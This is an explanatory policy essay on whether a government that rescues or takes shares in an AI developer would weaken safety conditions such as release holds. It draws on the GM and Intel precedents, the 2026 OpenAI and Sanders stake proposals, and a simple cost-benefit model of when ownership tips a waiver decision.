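# When a government rescues an AI firm: safety conditions against repayment

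## What a rescue with safety conditions would involve

In a rescue, a government pays public money to a firm that would otherwise fail, in return for a financial claim on the firm and promises about its conduct. The United States did this for several banks, the insurer AIG and General Motors in the financial crisis that began in 2008. A company that develops AI models could need the same help, and a government might ask it for promises about safety, such as letting outsiders test its models or keeping a dangerous one off the market. Keeping such promises can reduce the firm's revenue, and the government would bear part of that loss because of its financial claim on the firm.

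Suppose, with invented figures, that a government pays $30 billion for 300 million new shares in a failing AI developer. To break even, it must sell them for an average of $100 each. The rescue terms forbid the firm to release a new model until outside reviewers have passed it. Two years later, the shares trade at $80. The firm has finished a model that its managers expect to earn $1 billion a month, and investors think a launch would raise the share price above $100. But the reviewers find that the model is good at breaking into computer networks, and they ask for six more months. A competitor will probably launch a similar model in four. It is hard to see how the government could both insist on the review and help raise the price of its shares.

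### What the government gets for its money

How much the delay costs the government depends on the kind of claim it took. The simplest is a loan, which requires the firm to repay a fixed sum with interest by a fixed date. The lender benefits from a rising share price only through a lower risk of default. If the government in the example had lent its $30 billion, a six-month delay would cost it nothing as long as the firm kept up its payments, which a firm that recently ran out of cash might be unable to do.

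Preferred shares are partly like a loan and partly like common shares. They typically pay a set dividend, and if the firm closes, their holders are paid after the lenders but before the common shareholders. Their owner mostly cares whether the firm can afford the dividend. Common shares carry votes and a claim on whatever remains after the firm has paid everyone else, so their price moves with every change in expected revenue. If news of the six-month delay took the shares in the example from $80 to $72, the government's stake (the shares it owns) would lose $2.4 billion on paper, and the price would be even further from break-even.

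A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Suppose the government also holds warrants at $100. If the shares stand at $120 when the warrants expire, each warrant is worth $20. If they stand at $90 or $20, it is worth nothing. The holder therefore gains from a big rise but loses no more if the shares collapse than if they end slightly below $100. That is an awkward incentive for whoever decides whether a risky model goes on sale. Warrants are a realistic option for Washington, which took some along with its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*).

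All these claims create a repayment interest, meaning the government's wish to get its money back through loan repayments, dividends or a sale of shares. Governments can also hope for a profit. The Trump administration has often taken shares where earlier governments would have offered a grant or a bailout. According to Fortune (2026), its officials present this as help for businesses "in dire straits" that may also bring the Treasury a return.

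### Conditions that cost revenue

Rescue terms usually include promises that protect the government's money, such as a cap on executives' pay or a ban on dividends to other shareholders until the government exits. The government has a strong financial reason to enforce those promises. A safety condition is a duty in the rescue terms meant to reduce harm to others by limiting or slowing what the firm may do, and enforcing it may lower the value of the government's own claim.

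The review in the example is a release hold, which means the firm may not release a finished model until the model passes a test or review. The firm loses the sales it would have made in the meantime, and it may permanently lose customers to a competitor that releases first. The uncertainty also hurts the firm, since nobody knows at the start how long a serious review will take. Holds do not require a rescue. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, when the government owned no part of the company.

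A duty to admit outside testers looks cheaper, since the firm provides only access, some staff time and computing power. The main expense comes from what the contract requires after a bad result. If it requires nothing, the condition costs little because it barely restrains the firm, which can publish the finding and sell the model anyway.

Limits on use bar certain customers or purposes. A contract might restrict a model's strongest hacking abilities to vetted security firms, or forbid the firm to sell the model for use in weapons. Such a limit removes a whole line of business and, unlike a hold, does not end when a reviewer gives approval. Required safety spending, by contrast, takes a known amount out of the budget each year for research, monitoring or security, so investors can price it easily. Officials can easily check the amount spent, but they will have more trouble checking whether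 it improved safety or whether the firm moved existing engineers under a new budget heading.

### Four ways a condition can weaken

A government may never write a safety condition, or it may write one and then amend it, waive it, or leave it unenforced. Some of these are much easier for an outsider to see than others.

A government can ask for the most during a rescue, because the firm has no other way to survive. It can press very hard even when the firm is not about to collapse. According to board papers that Primack quoted, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". A weak bargaining position is therefore a poor explanation for a rescue agreement without safety terms. The officials may have had a weekend to save the company and no one in the room who knew what to ask for. They may also have left the terms out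 because they wanted the shares to recover. The agreement would omit safety in either case, so its text alone would not show the reason.

An amendment changes the text with the agreement of both sides. In the example, the government and the firm might cut the longest permitted review from six months to two, or replace a duty to pass the review with a duty to "take account of" its findings. If they publish the amended text, others can compare it with the original. Some amendments are sensible, because tests improve and a condition drafted in a hurry may block harmless products. A looser text is therefore not by itself a sign that the government put repayment ahead of safety.

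A waiver formally releases the firm from a safety condition, for one model or permanently, without changing the condition's wording. Someone has to sign it, usually with a reason and a date, and a legislature can summon that person to explain. Because they leave this signed record, waivers are easier to count than any other way of relaxing the conditions.

Non-enforcement is the hardest to identify. The condition stays in the contract, the firm breaks it, and the government does not act. Suppose the firm in the example offers its model to 50,000 "preview customers" in the second month of the review. Officials could call this a breach and demand penalties. They could also decide that a preview is not a release, open an inquiry that outlasts the review, or fail to check. In those last three cases, no one signs anything and the wording of the contract does not change.

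A study that counted only waivers would therefore miss many important retreats from the safety conditions, probably including the worst, because a government embarrassed by its retreat has reason to choose a less visible form. Governments that own no shares also grant waivers and overlook breaches, under pressure from industry or because they lack staff. Blaming a retreat on the government's interest in repayment therefore requires some evidence that it would have enforced the conditions without that interest.

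### The position in December 2026

No government has yet rescued an AI developer on safety conditions. Sherer's 2026 report for the Open Markets Institute, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urged policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) told Democrats to refuse to rescue the industry if it falls. At least one leading developer, Anthropic, looks far from needing a rescue. Its shares now trade publicly, and Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reported that they soared on November 30, 2026, the same day its chief executive shared an essay calling for significant federal regulation of AI.

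It has become common for the US government to own shares in companies. It held stakes in 41 at the start of December, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and many of those companies were in no danger. In August 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a stake in the chip designer Nvidia because it did not need financial support, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*. But by December 2026 President Trump had publicly mused about taking one, and senior White House officials were saying that people should take his comments seriously, though there was no deal. In the 2008 crisis, by contrast, the government took stakes in order to stabilize each company and then get out, as Patterson and Mallaby recalled in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations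 podcast.

The dispute that came nearest to a rescue of a named AI developer began in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for the debt behind its heavy spending on data centers. A backstop here is a guarantee that the government will repay the lenders if the company cannot. It costs the government nothing up front and lets the company borrow more cheaply, but taxpayers take on the lenders' risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disowned the idea the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) quotes his post, which said that the company did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centers and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that lose in the market. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, still wrote to White House officials that month to demand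 assurances that they would not bail out OpenAI or any competitor, Quartz reported.

Unusually, the government would have had to write the conditions for a guarantee in good times, when the company could still borrow elsewhere and had less reason to accept them.

By mid-2026 the argument had moved from guarantees to shares. Trump confirmed in June that officials were considering ways for the public to become "a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). White House officials had by then been discussing the idea with Altman for over a year. At the start of July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, and that Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a common fund. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued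 OpenAI's share at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's $852 billion valuation in its March funding round. The model for the common fund was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, filed a bill in June 2026 that would take ten times as much. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies, through what Patterson described as a one-time tax paid in stock. The government would also get seats on the companies' boards. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year.

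Neither plan is a rescue, because neither would give the companies public money. Under OpenAI's proposal the company would donate the shares, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* noted that this would need no taxpayer funding. Sanders's plan is a tax. The government would therefore have no break-even price to reach, and no minister would have to explain a loss to the legislature.

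The government would still gain from a higher share price. If OpenAI's value fell by a tenth from its March level, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion and a 50% stake about $43 billion. A promised dividend would add to the pressure because households would notice a smaller check. Paying $1,000 to some 340 million people would cost about $340 billion a year, close to 5% of Sanders's fund. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* observed that if the administration accepted the shares, it would have "a vested interest" when it weighed whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

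A donated stake could also make a later rescue more likely. Mallaby, who thinks OpenAI's finances are weak, read the offer as a signal to investors that the government would keep the company in business. Patterson was less convinced, pointing to OpenAI's ready access to capital. If Mallaby is right and the company still failed, the government would enter rescue talks owning shares it could lose, even though it had not yet spent any money.

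Both proposals have stalled before becoming law. OpenAI's would probably need an act of Congress, as NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) pointed out, and neither the company nor the administration has announced a transfer of shares. Patterson expected Congress to do little once its members left in August to campaign for the midterm elections. The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from a political action committee, later complained that members had gone home without passing any enforceable rule. Interest in public ownership has nonetheless spread beyond the administration that revived it. Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026) reported in October that progressives were already considering how they might use government stakes for their own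 goals as they looked ahead to the 2028 election.

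## The case that an owner seeking repayment will weaken its conditions

A government that owns shares in an AI developer loses money when it makes that developer wait. Many critics of the government stakes proposed in 2026 concluded that it would therefore do so less often. Most of them were considering shares that a company would donate or pay as a tax. The conflict should be sharper in a rescue, because the officials who approved the payment will have to explain any loss.

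### The critics and what they said

Nat Purser, who advises on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, warned that nobody should want a government that becomes less willing to enforce safety rules because enforcement would cut the value of its own investment. This is a paraphrase from Scenarica's *The Shareholder's Brake*, an unsigned newsletter, which credits a Techtimes article of July 2, 2026. Because the warning concerns willingness, it covers a government that quietly ignores a breach as well as one that signs a waiver.

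Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, raised the same problem about new laws. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes him asking, "do you pass a regulation that might impinge on the profitability of a company" in which the government holds a stake? King called this a "built-in conflict of interest". A government that rescued an AI firm would face this conflict both in the rescue contract and in any general AI law, since the law would also bind the firm it owns.

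Senator Warren's version is harder to trace. According to Quartz, she worries that a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would give the government a powerful incentive to rescue the company if it got into trouble, and to regulate safety less strictly in the meantime. The wording is Quartz's, and the part about safety appears in none of three letters that Warren wrote on related subjects. Her November 2025 letter against a bailout deals with loan guarantees and tax credits (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In a June 2026 letter, she accused Treasury Secretary Bessent of giving leading AI companies a "free pass" at the expense of Americans' safety (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), but she was objecting to the administration's decision to make its new review of advanced models optional, and she did not mention government shares.

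Warren's best evidence for the conflict is in an older letter about Intel, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) also published. In 2024 the Biden administration awarded Intel nearly $8 billion under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes US chip factories. Intel promised to invest over $100 billion in American plants, generally not to buy back its own shares for five years, to work closely with unions and to share any excess profits with the government. It would receive the money in stages as it met milestones. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted the award into shares. Intel then told investors that its obligations under the act "will be considered discharged", as far as the law allows. Warren read the filings to mean that the ban on buybacks now covers only the CHIPS money itself. The government also agreed to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends on all but a few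 matters.

That waiver came with the deal that made the government an owner. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, Axios reported, although chip stocks in general had rallied. Still, the case only partly supports Purser. Intel's promises concerned factories, workers and profits, not safety. President Trump had called the CHIPS Act a "horrible, horrible thing" months before the deal, and may have wanted to drop its conditions regardless of the share price. Warren did not conclude that governments should avoid stakes. She had cosponsored an amendment with Senator Sanders that would have required the government to take shares, warrants or senior debt in return for CHIPS money.

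Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Schneier (2026) argued more broadly in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that ownership would give the government reasons to clear away regulations, permit the exploitation of workers and users, suppress competition and promote AI where it is inappropriate. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of a public fund's holding would double, so they expect its managers to support chip sales at home and abroad as eagerly as any private investor. The example fits Senator Sanders's bill, which covers semiconductor manufacturers as well as AI developers, as Wu (2026) pointed out in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*. US limits on chip exports would therefore reduce the value of the government's own shares.

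They cite Norway as a precedent, because its public wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They say these stakes have not made the companies greener, while the government's dependence on the companies has held back its climate policy. But they name no climate measure that Norway gave up to protect its shares. Norway also taxes oil profits heavily, and a government that relied on those taxes but owned no shares might have been just as reluctant to adopt stronger climate policy.

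People in more than one political camp share this worry. Michael Bloomberg, founder of the media company Bloomberg, wrote in July that a stake would turn Washington from a regulator into an investor with a profit motive and lead to "cronyism", according to Fortune (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* raised the same concern about investigations, product liability and competition law, and called for firewalls between the government's roles. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, warned of a conflict of interest once a government takes a stake in an AI lab, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* reported. She does not oppose public investment, however, and in *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) she recommended that Americans look closely at China's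 systematic approach to it.

Some critics suspect that the companies want this conflict of interest. Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires accept the idea of government ownership because they expect to gain more from favorable policy than they give up in shares. A newsletter called Roko's Basilisk similarly argued that a government with a $42.6 billion stake in OpenAI has reason to avoid delaying the company's launches. A rescued firm gives up shares because it has no alternative, but it also gains a government owner with a financial reason to favor it.

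### A loss on the government's own books

Scenarica gives the fullest account of how the pressure for repayment would affect a safety decision. Suppose a public fund holds 5% of OpenAI at the March valuation, and a safety agency proposes a six-month release hold that would cut the company's value by 10%. The hold would cost the fund about $4.3 billion, rather than the "more than two billion" that Scenarica gives. Someone responsible for the fund's returns would attend the meeting about the hold and have a duty to mention that loss, even if nobody were corrupt. The official who wants the hold would have no comparable figure, because the harm that a successful hold prevents never occurs.

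Senator Sanders's bill would create a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI to run the fund in the public interest, and the commission might face this problem. Scenarica expects professional standards to survive any single decision, but is less confident that they would survive a hundred decisions over ten years of budgets and appointments. Officials might ask for slightly more proof of danger each time without ever deciding to go easy on the companies. The State of AI, another commentary, observes that the hard cases in a review before release are always ambiguous. An official could therefore favor the company in those cases and still give a respectable argument for each decision.

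Investing in AI's *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?* applied the point to testing. It asked what would happen if the government's own safety institute wanted to require costly evaluations before a new model's release. Its author, who used Google's Gemini for the analysis, rather likes the idea of public stakes but doubts that governments can be wise enough owners.

These writers describe an incentive, but none reports a case in which an official softened an AI rule to protect a government holding. The $4.3 billion also overstates the temptation for a patient owner. If the model passes review after six months and sells well, much of the lost value should return, and the lasting loss is the sales the company missed. A government that plans to sell its shares or faces an election within months has less reason to be patient.

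### Are banks and carmakers a fair comparison?

The United States has previously owned parts of companies it regulated. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency, took shares in thousands of banks during the Depression, and after 2008 the Treasury held most of General Motors and large pieces of the banking system. Scenarica calls these cases a poor guide to AI. A bank's owner and regulator both want the bank to be solvent, and a carmaker's owner and regulators both want the company to be healthy. But an AI regulator may have to hold back a product that works well and would sell.

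OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at Washington's request. The model had crossed the company's own high-risk threshold for cyberattack ability, and OpenAI at first supplied it to only about twenty vetted partners. Its hacking ability would not have put customers off, because it was part of what made the model powerful, and an owner interested only in revenue would have wanted the model on sale.

But Scenarica draws the contrast too sharply. Bank capital rules make banks rely more on shareholders' money and less on borrowing, which can lower shareholders' returns. A safety recall costs a healthy carmaker money to prevent injuries. Scenarica itself mentions that Washington was writing fuel-economy rules for General Motors while it owned most of the company, and those rules had nothing to do with keeping the company solvent. Scenarica also counts Norwegian oil among the cases where owner and regulator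 agree, but Sanders and Schneier cite Norway because they think ownership interfered with regulation.

Carmakers usually recall cars they have already sold, often after accidents have shown what is wrong, whereas a release hold stops the first sale because of a test result and a prediction. The record of General Motors can therefore help show whether an owner tolerates costly safety rules, but it is weaker evidence of whether an owner would block its company's most promising product before anyone has been hurt.

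### Promises that are rational to make and later rational to break

Economists call this kind of problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a government can sincerely announce a policy and then have good reason to abandon it. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would stay away. But once there are enough houses, protecting them costs less than letting them flood, so a sensible government pays for the levees. People can predict this, so they build there despite the announcement.

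The government in the example makes the best available choice at each date. It fails because its best choice changes after others have acted.

A rescue could go the same way. When the government signs the deal, a safety condition benefits it in ways besides preventing harm. The condition wins votes in the legislature and helps the government answer the charge that it is handing public money to a dangerous company. It may also lower the price of the shares, because any buyer should pay less for a firm that has to wait for reviewers. Two years later, the government already has the votes and the shares. The condition's remaining benefit is that it prevents harm, and dropping it would raise the value of shares that the government bought cheaply. In the example with 300 million shares trading at $80, a waiver that pushed the price to $100 would add $6 billion to the government's holding.

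If the firm's managers expect the government to waive its safety conditions, they have less reason to hire safety staff early or to leave room in the schedule for a long review. The review then finds more problems and takes longer, which makes enforcement more expensive and gives the government more reason to grant a waiver.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied a related problem in socialist economies. State-owned firms that lost money rarely closed, because the state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or higher permitted prices. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expected such help had little reason to control costs. A rescued AI developer has even more reason to expect help, because it has already received it once. If the government does not dare ask the legislature for a second $10 billion, it can instead waive a release hold, which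 works like an off-budget subsidy by letting the firm raise the cash from customers.

Kornai's rescuers were states with many motives. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender interested only in money can behave the same way. The lender cannot tell good projects from slow ones at the start. Suppose, with invented figures, that every project costs $10 billion, and that a slow one then needs another $10 billion before repaying $15 billion. A lender who knew in advance that a project was slow would refuse it, because it loses $5 billion overall. But once the lender has spent the first $10 billion, stopping would lose all of it, while paying another $10 billion to get $15 billion back cuts the total loss to $5 billion. The lender therefore pays again. Borrowers with slow projects know this will happen,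 so they apply.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a small lender that cannot afford the second round on its own finds refinancing less attractive, so its threat to stop is more believable. A national government can nearly always find the money, so its threats to a rescued firm are weak. If the firm breaks a safety condition, the government can threaten to cut off funding or demand repayment, but doing so might destroy the company it has just spent $30 billion to save.

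The conflict-of-interest argument is much stronger for conditions that keep a product off the market than for penalties the firm can pay in cash. If a government with a 60% stake fines the firm $5 billion, it collects the whole fine while its shares lose about $3 billion in value. As long as the firm survives, the government gains about $2 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

Strictly, Dewatripont and Maskin's reasoning also makes the break-even price irrelevant. The $30 billion is already spent, so a purely rational owner would consider only what it can still recover. But ministers may care about breaking even, because they would have to announce a loss to taxpayers if they sold at $98 a share and could announce a profit at $101, though the difference to the budget is small. If so, the pressure for a waiver could be greatest when the price is just below break-even.

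### A worked model

How large must a stake be before it changes a decision? A simple model gives an answer, though it depends heavily on the figures that go in. Let B be the value of the harm that a safety condition prevents, and C its cost to society as a whole. L is the value the firm loses by obeying, and s is the government's stake as a share of the company. Finally, k is the extra weight that officials give to a dollar of budget money compared with a dollar belonging to anyone else. The government keeps the condition if

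B > C + k·s·L

A government without shares has s = 0, so it compares only benefit and cost. An owner also bears part of the firm's loss, equal to s·L. C already includes that loss, since it covers everybody's losses. The last term adds it again to the extent that officials care more about public money than about other money.

Suppose a release hold lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, so B is $10 billion. Suppose also that the hold costs the firm $8 billion and that this is the whole cost to society, so C and L are both $8 billion. Let k be 1, so officials count each dollar the Treasury loses as two.

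| Government's stake | Its share of the firm's loss | Total weighed against the $10bn benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $8.0bn | Keep |
| 5% | $0.4bn | $8.4bn | Keep |
| 25% | $2.0bn | $10.0bn | Tipping point |
| 60% | $4.8bn | $12.8bn | Waive |

The tipping point is an ownership stake of (B − C)/(k·L), here 2/8, or 25%. In every row, the hold leaves society $2 billion better off. A government with a 60% stake gives up that benefit to avoid a $4.8 billion loss to its budget.

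The model also shows how a government could come to break its promise. Before the rescue, the government owns nothing, so it compares $10 billion with $8 billion and sincerely wants the condition. If it then takes 60% of the company, the same officials, with the same evidence, prefer to waive the condition.

With these figures, the conflict argument is weak against OpenAI's proposed gift of a 5% stake, which provoked much of it, and stronger against a large rescue or Senator Sanders's bill. A 5% stake changes the decision only when the condition's benefit is between $8 billion and $8.4 billion, where the decision was close anyway. At 60%, roughly the stake the Treasury held in General Motors, the range is $8 billion to $12.8 billion. The 50% stake in Sanders's bill would also lead the government to waive the condition in the example.

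### What the argument needs

If k is zero, the last term disappears and the stake has no effect, even if the government owns the entire firm. Ownership weakens safety conditions only if k is positive, meaning that officials mind a loss to the Treasury more than an equal loss to somebody else.

A government has one good reason to count a repaid dollar as worth more than a dollar. Replacing a lost dollar through taxes costs the economy more than a dollar, because taxes discourage some work and investment. Suppose the extra cost is 30 cents, so k is 0.3. The tipping point then rises to about 83%, and the owner with a 60% stake keeps the hold. In this example, the cost of taxation is not enough to produce the result critics fear.

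The rest has to come from politics. A fall in the share price is public the same day, and opponents can name the minister who approved the rescue. Voters will never see an accident that a release hold prevented. Officials who expect blame for a fall in the share price and no credit for preventing an accident may well act as if k were 1 or more. The weight also depends on who decides, since a Treasury team whose job is to recover the money will care more about the share price than a safety agency will. Defenders of government ownership try to use that difference by separating the two bodies.

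Some proposals would deliberately raise k. *Treasury Inc*, a law article on the shares that the Treasury acquired through TARP, the US rescue fund of 2008, modeled the incentives of political officials who control a company's shares. It recommended that Congress give the Treasury a legal duty to maximize the value of its investment, and Senators Warner and Corker introduced legislation based on the idea. Such a duty might stop politicians from using companies for favors. But if the same officials also controlled a safety condition, and the duty covered that decision, they would have to ignore both B and C, consider only the share price, and waive every condition that cost the firm money.

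Even without owning shares, a government has some financial interest in an AI company's profits. The US federal corporate tax takes 21% of profits, so if officials give budget money a lot of extra weight, they would already tend to be somewhat lenient with every profitable AI company. A stake adds to this interest, and the addition could matter more than usual in a rescued firm, because a company with large past losses may pay little tax for years.

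A government could also waive the hold without giving public money any extra weight, because B rests on an estimate of risk that nobody can make precisely. If the reviewers had judged that the hold reduced the chance of catastrophe by 0.7 points, B would be $7 billion, and even a government without shares would waive the hold. At two points, B would be $20 billion, and a sole owner would keep it. Officials who hope for a higher share price may find the firm's lower estimate more persuasive than the reviewers' higher one, and to an outsider their decision would look like an ordinary disagreement about evidence.

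### Customers lost to a rival

So far the firm's loss and society's loss have been equal, which is unlikely when the firm has competitors. If customers tired of waiting buy a similar model elsewhere, the firm loses the sale, but the customers still get what they need and the rival earns the money. If the hold costs the firm $8 billion and $6 billion of that goes to a domestic rival, society loses only $2 billion.

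Suppose the hold also prevents $5 billion of expected harm. A government without a stake would keep the hold, because that harm exceeds the $2 billion the hold costs the country. With a 60% stake and k at 1, the government also counts $4.8 billion for its share of the firm's loss, so it grants a waiver. It would do the same with any stake above 37.5%. Ownership has led officials to count money that moved from the firm to a rival as a loss to the country. This should happen more often in more competitive markets, because rivals gain a larger part of what the firm loses.

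Competition can also reduce the benefit of the hold. If a rival's model is just as good at breaking into networks and nobody holds it back, attackers can use that one, and the condition prevents much less than $5 billion of harm. A government might then have a sound reason, unrelated to its shares, to drop the condition. If the rival is foreign, the government may also decide that the lost sales are a national loss after all. Officials who really wanted a higher share price could use either argument.

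### How a lender's incentives differ

A late launch costs a lender money only if it makes default more likely, so in the model the expected loss on the loan replaces s·L.

Suppose the government has lent $30 billion and would recover half of it if the firm went bankrupt. If the firm has plenty of cash, a release hold might raise the chance of bankruptcy by one percentage point, an expected loss of $0.15 billion. With the original figures and k at 1, the government weighs $8.15 billion against the $10 billion benefit and keeps the hold. If the firm is close to running out of money, the hold might raise the chance by 20 points. The expected loss is then $3 billion, which brings the total to $11 billion, and the government waives the hold. It would start to favor a waiver once the hold raised the chance of bankruptcy by more than about 13 points.

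A lender to a healthy firm may even want more caution than the contract requires. Unlike a shareholder, it earns nothing extra if a new model is a huge success rather than a modest one, but it could lose billions if the model causes an accident and the lawsuits bankrupt the company. But a government that lends would be most tempted to weaken its safety conditions in the first months after the rescue, when the firm most needs something to sell.

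## The case that a government can own a firm and still enforce its conditions

The conflict-of-interest argument assumes that the officials who want a higher share price also decide whether the firm must obey its safety conditions. The Obama administration tried to avoid that problem when it rescued General Motors in 2009 by promising to set its terms at the start and then leave the company alone. Ralph Nader, the car safety campaigner, told Congress later that year that a majority owner should not be so passive. Others would let the government keep its shares but give someone else the power to waive a condition.

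### Set the terms, then stay out

The U.S. Treasury published its principles for acting as a shareholder on May 31, 2009, as it prepared to put another $30.1 billion into GM and take about 60% of the shares. *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring* (2009), a Treasury fact sheet, lists four. The government would sell its shares "as soon as practicable". It reserved the right to set "upfront conditions" when a company asked for substantial help. Once those were in place, it would manage its shares "in a hands-off, commercial manner", without interfering in daily operations or putting government employees on the board. It would vote only on "core governance issues", such as the choice of directors and major transactions. According to CBS News, an official who briefed reporters that night stressed that the administration had never wanted the shares.

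This approach could protect a safety condition, such as a release hold, because the condition would be part of a contract the firm had signed and was bound by. The government would not need to win a shareholder vote to keep the hold in force, and the other shareholders could not vote to remove it. The promise to stay out concerns the government's shares, so officials could keep that promise and still enforce the contract.

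The companies the Treasury rescued accepted limits on dividends, share buybacks, lobbying and executive pay, and had to certify that they were complying, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (Brown and Clowers, 2009), testimony to a House subcommittee from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Chrysler also had to keep its US production at 90% of the 2008 level or make at least 40% of its US sales volume in the country. This production requirement did more for American workers than for the Treasury's return, and the Treasury agreed to it while saying that it would not use its shares to pursue social policy.

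The limits on executive pay are the best evidence that an owner can enforce its terms. Congress wrote them into law, and the Treasury created a separate office, the Special Master, to apply them. The Special Master generally rejected the companies' first proposals for their 25 best-paid executives and held most salaries to $500,000, with the rest paid mainly in shares. At the time, the Treasury owned most of GM and about a third of Citigroup, so it was restricting pay at companies whose recovery it needed. But bonuses at rescued companies had caused a public outcry, so officials had a political reason to be strict. A pay cap also costs a company far less than a six-month delay to its main product.

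The 2009 principles do not cover safety. The Treasury said its upfront conditions were meant to protect taxpayers, promote financial stability and encourage growth. Officials who copied that text for an AI rescue would have to add a fourth purpose, protecting people outside the company.

A promise to stay out of management can also become an excuse for not enforcing conditions. Managers normally choose launch dates, so a firm that offered its model to "preview customers" during a release hold could argue that the government had promised not to interfere. That would give officials who wanted to avoid a fight a respectable reason to do nothing. The word "commercial" makes this worse, because a commercial owner would usually want the model on sale. By July 2009 the Treasury's list of principles for the carmakers also included maximizing the return on its investment, according to GAO's *TARP*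 (2011).

The administration did not always stay out of GM's business decisions. President Obama's opposition had already all but ended GM's idea of moving its headquarters to a Detroit suburb, as Truth on the Market's *Government Ownership of GM* (2009) complained.

The plan to leave quickly creates a different problem, because some conditions end when the firm repays. After Bank of America repaid its rescue money on December 9, 2009, the Special Master no longer reviewed pay for its second tier of well-paid staff. Ending a pay cap at repayment makes sense because the public's money is no longer at risk, but a model that is good at breaking into computer networks is just as dangerous after the government sells its last share. A safety condition therefore needs its own end date, which will lower the price buyers offer for the government's shares.

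Some evidence suggests that governments can be hands-off owners. In *The Government as a Shareholder*, Kole and Mulherin (1997) found that companies the US government held as a temporary custodian performed about as well as private companies in the same industries. This is more reassuring about political meddling than about safety, because an owner that behaves like a private investor will probably dislike a release hold as much as a private investor would.

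### An owner that uses its votes

Nader and his colleague Robert Weissman spoke to the same House subcommittee on the same day as the GAO officials. In *The U.S. Government as Dominant Shareholder* (Nader and Weissman, 2009), they argued that the government had taken large stakes in GM, Citigroup and AIG because their managers had failed, so it made no sense to defer to management afterward. They wanted the government to take board seats in proportion to its shares. At GM, they said, it should demand more spending on safety and quick adoption of existing technology, including better seat belts and collision-avoidance systems. It could also order GM to exceed the new fuel-economy standard of 35.5 miles per gallon, which they said would be easier than tightening the rule for the whole industry. Before selling its shares, the government should make sure that the company would continue to pursue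 these goals.

A government that acted as an active owner of an AI developer could respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when it negotiated the rescue. It could also threaten to replace the directors, which is more believable than threatening to cut off the firm's money because it wouldn't destroy the company. Davidoff (2011), in *Uncomfortable Embrace*, thought the Treasury had been so nervous about political influence that it often failed to secure even the power to remove a majority of directors. He wanted the Treasury to have that power mainly to protect its investment, but it would be just as useful against managers who broke a safety condition.

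Nader and Weissman mostly chose examples in which they expected safety to be profitable. "Safety sells", they wrote, and they thought pressure on GM would almost certainly pay off financially. They also accepted that the government had obligations to the other shareholders, and could direct a company only if it did not reduce the company's value. A release hold on a dangerous but popular model would reduce that value. Their testimony is therefore a better argument for safety spending that managers have wrongly neglected than for keeping a profitable product off the market.

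Senator Sanders's bill would go further. His *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* proposed giving the government as many seats on each board as the other owners have. Its seats and votes would let it "block decisions that hurt our citizens", according to a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies*. Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, according to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

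Half the board seats would be enough to block a launch that needed a majority vote. But managers approve many decisions without a board vote, so the company's rules would have to require one for every important release. The government's directors would also have reasons to vote yes. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the plan envisions money for housing as well as dividends for the public. Both would depend on the companies' success.

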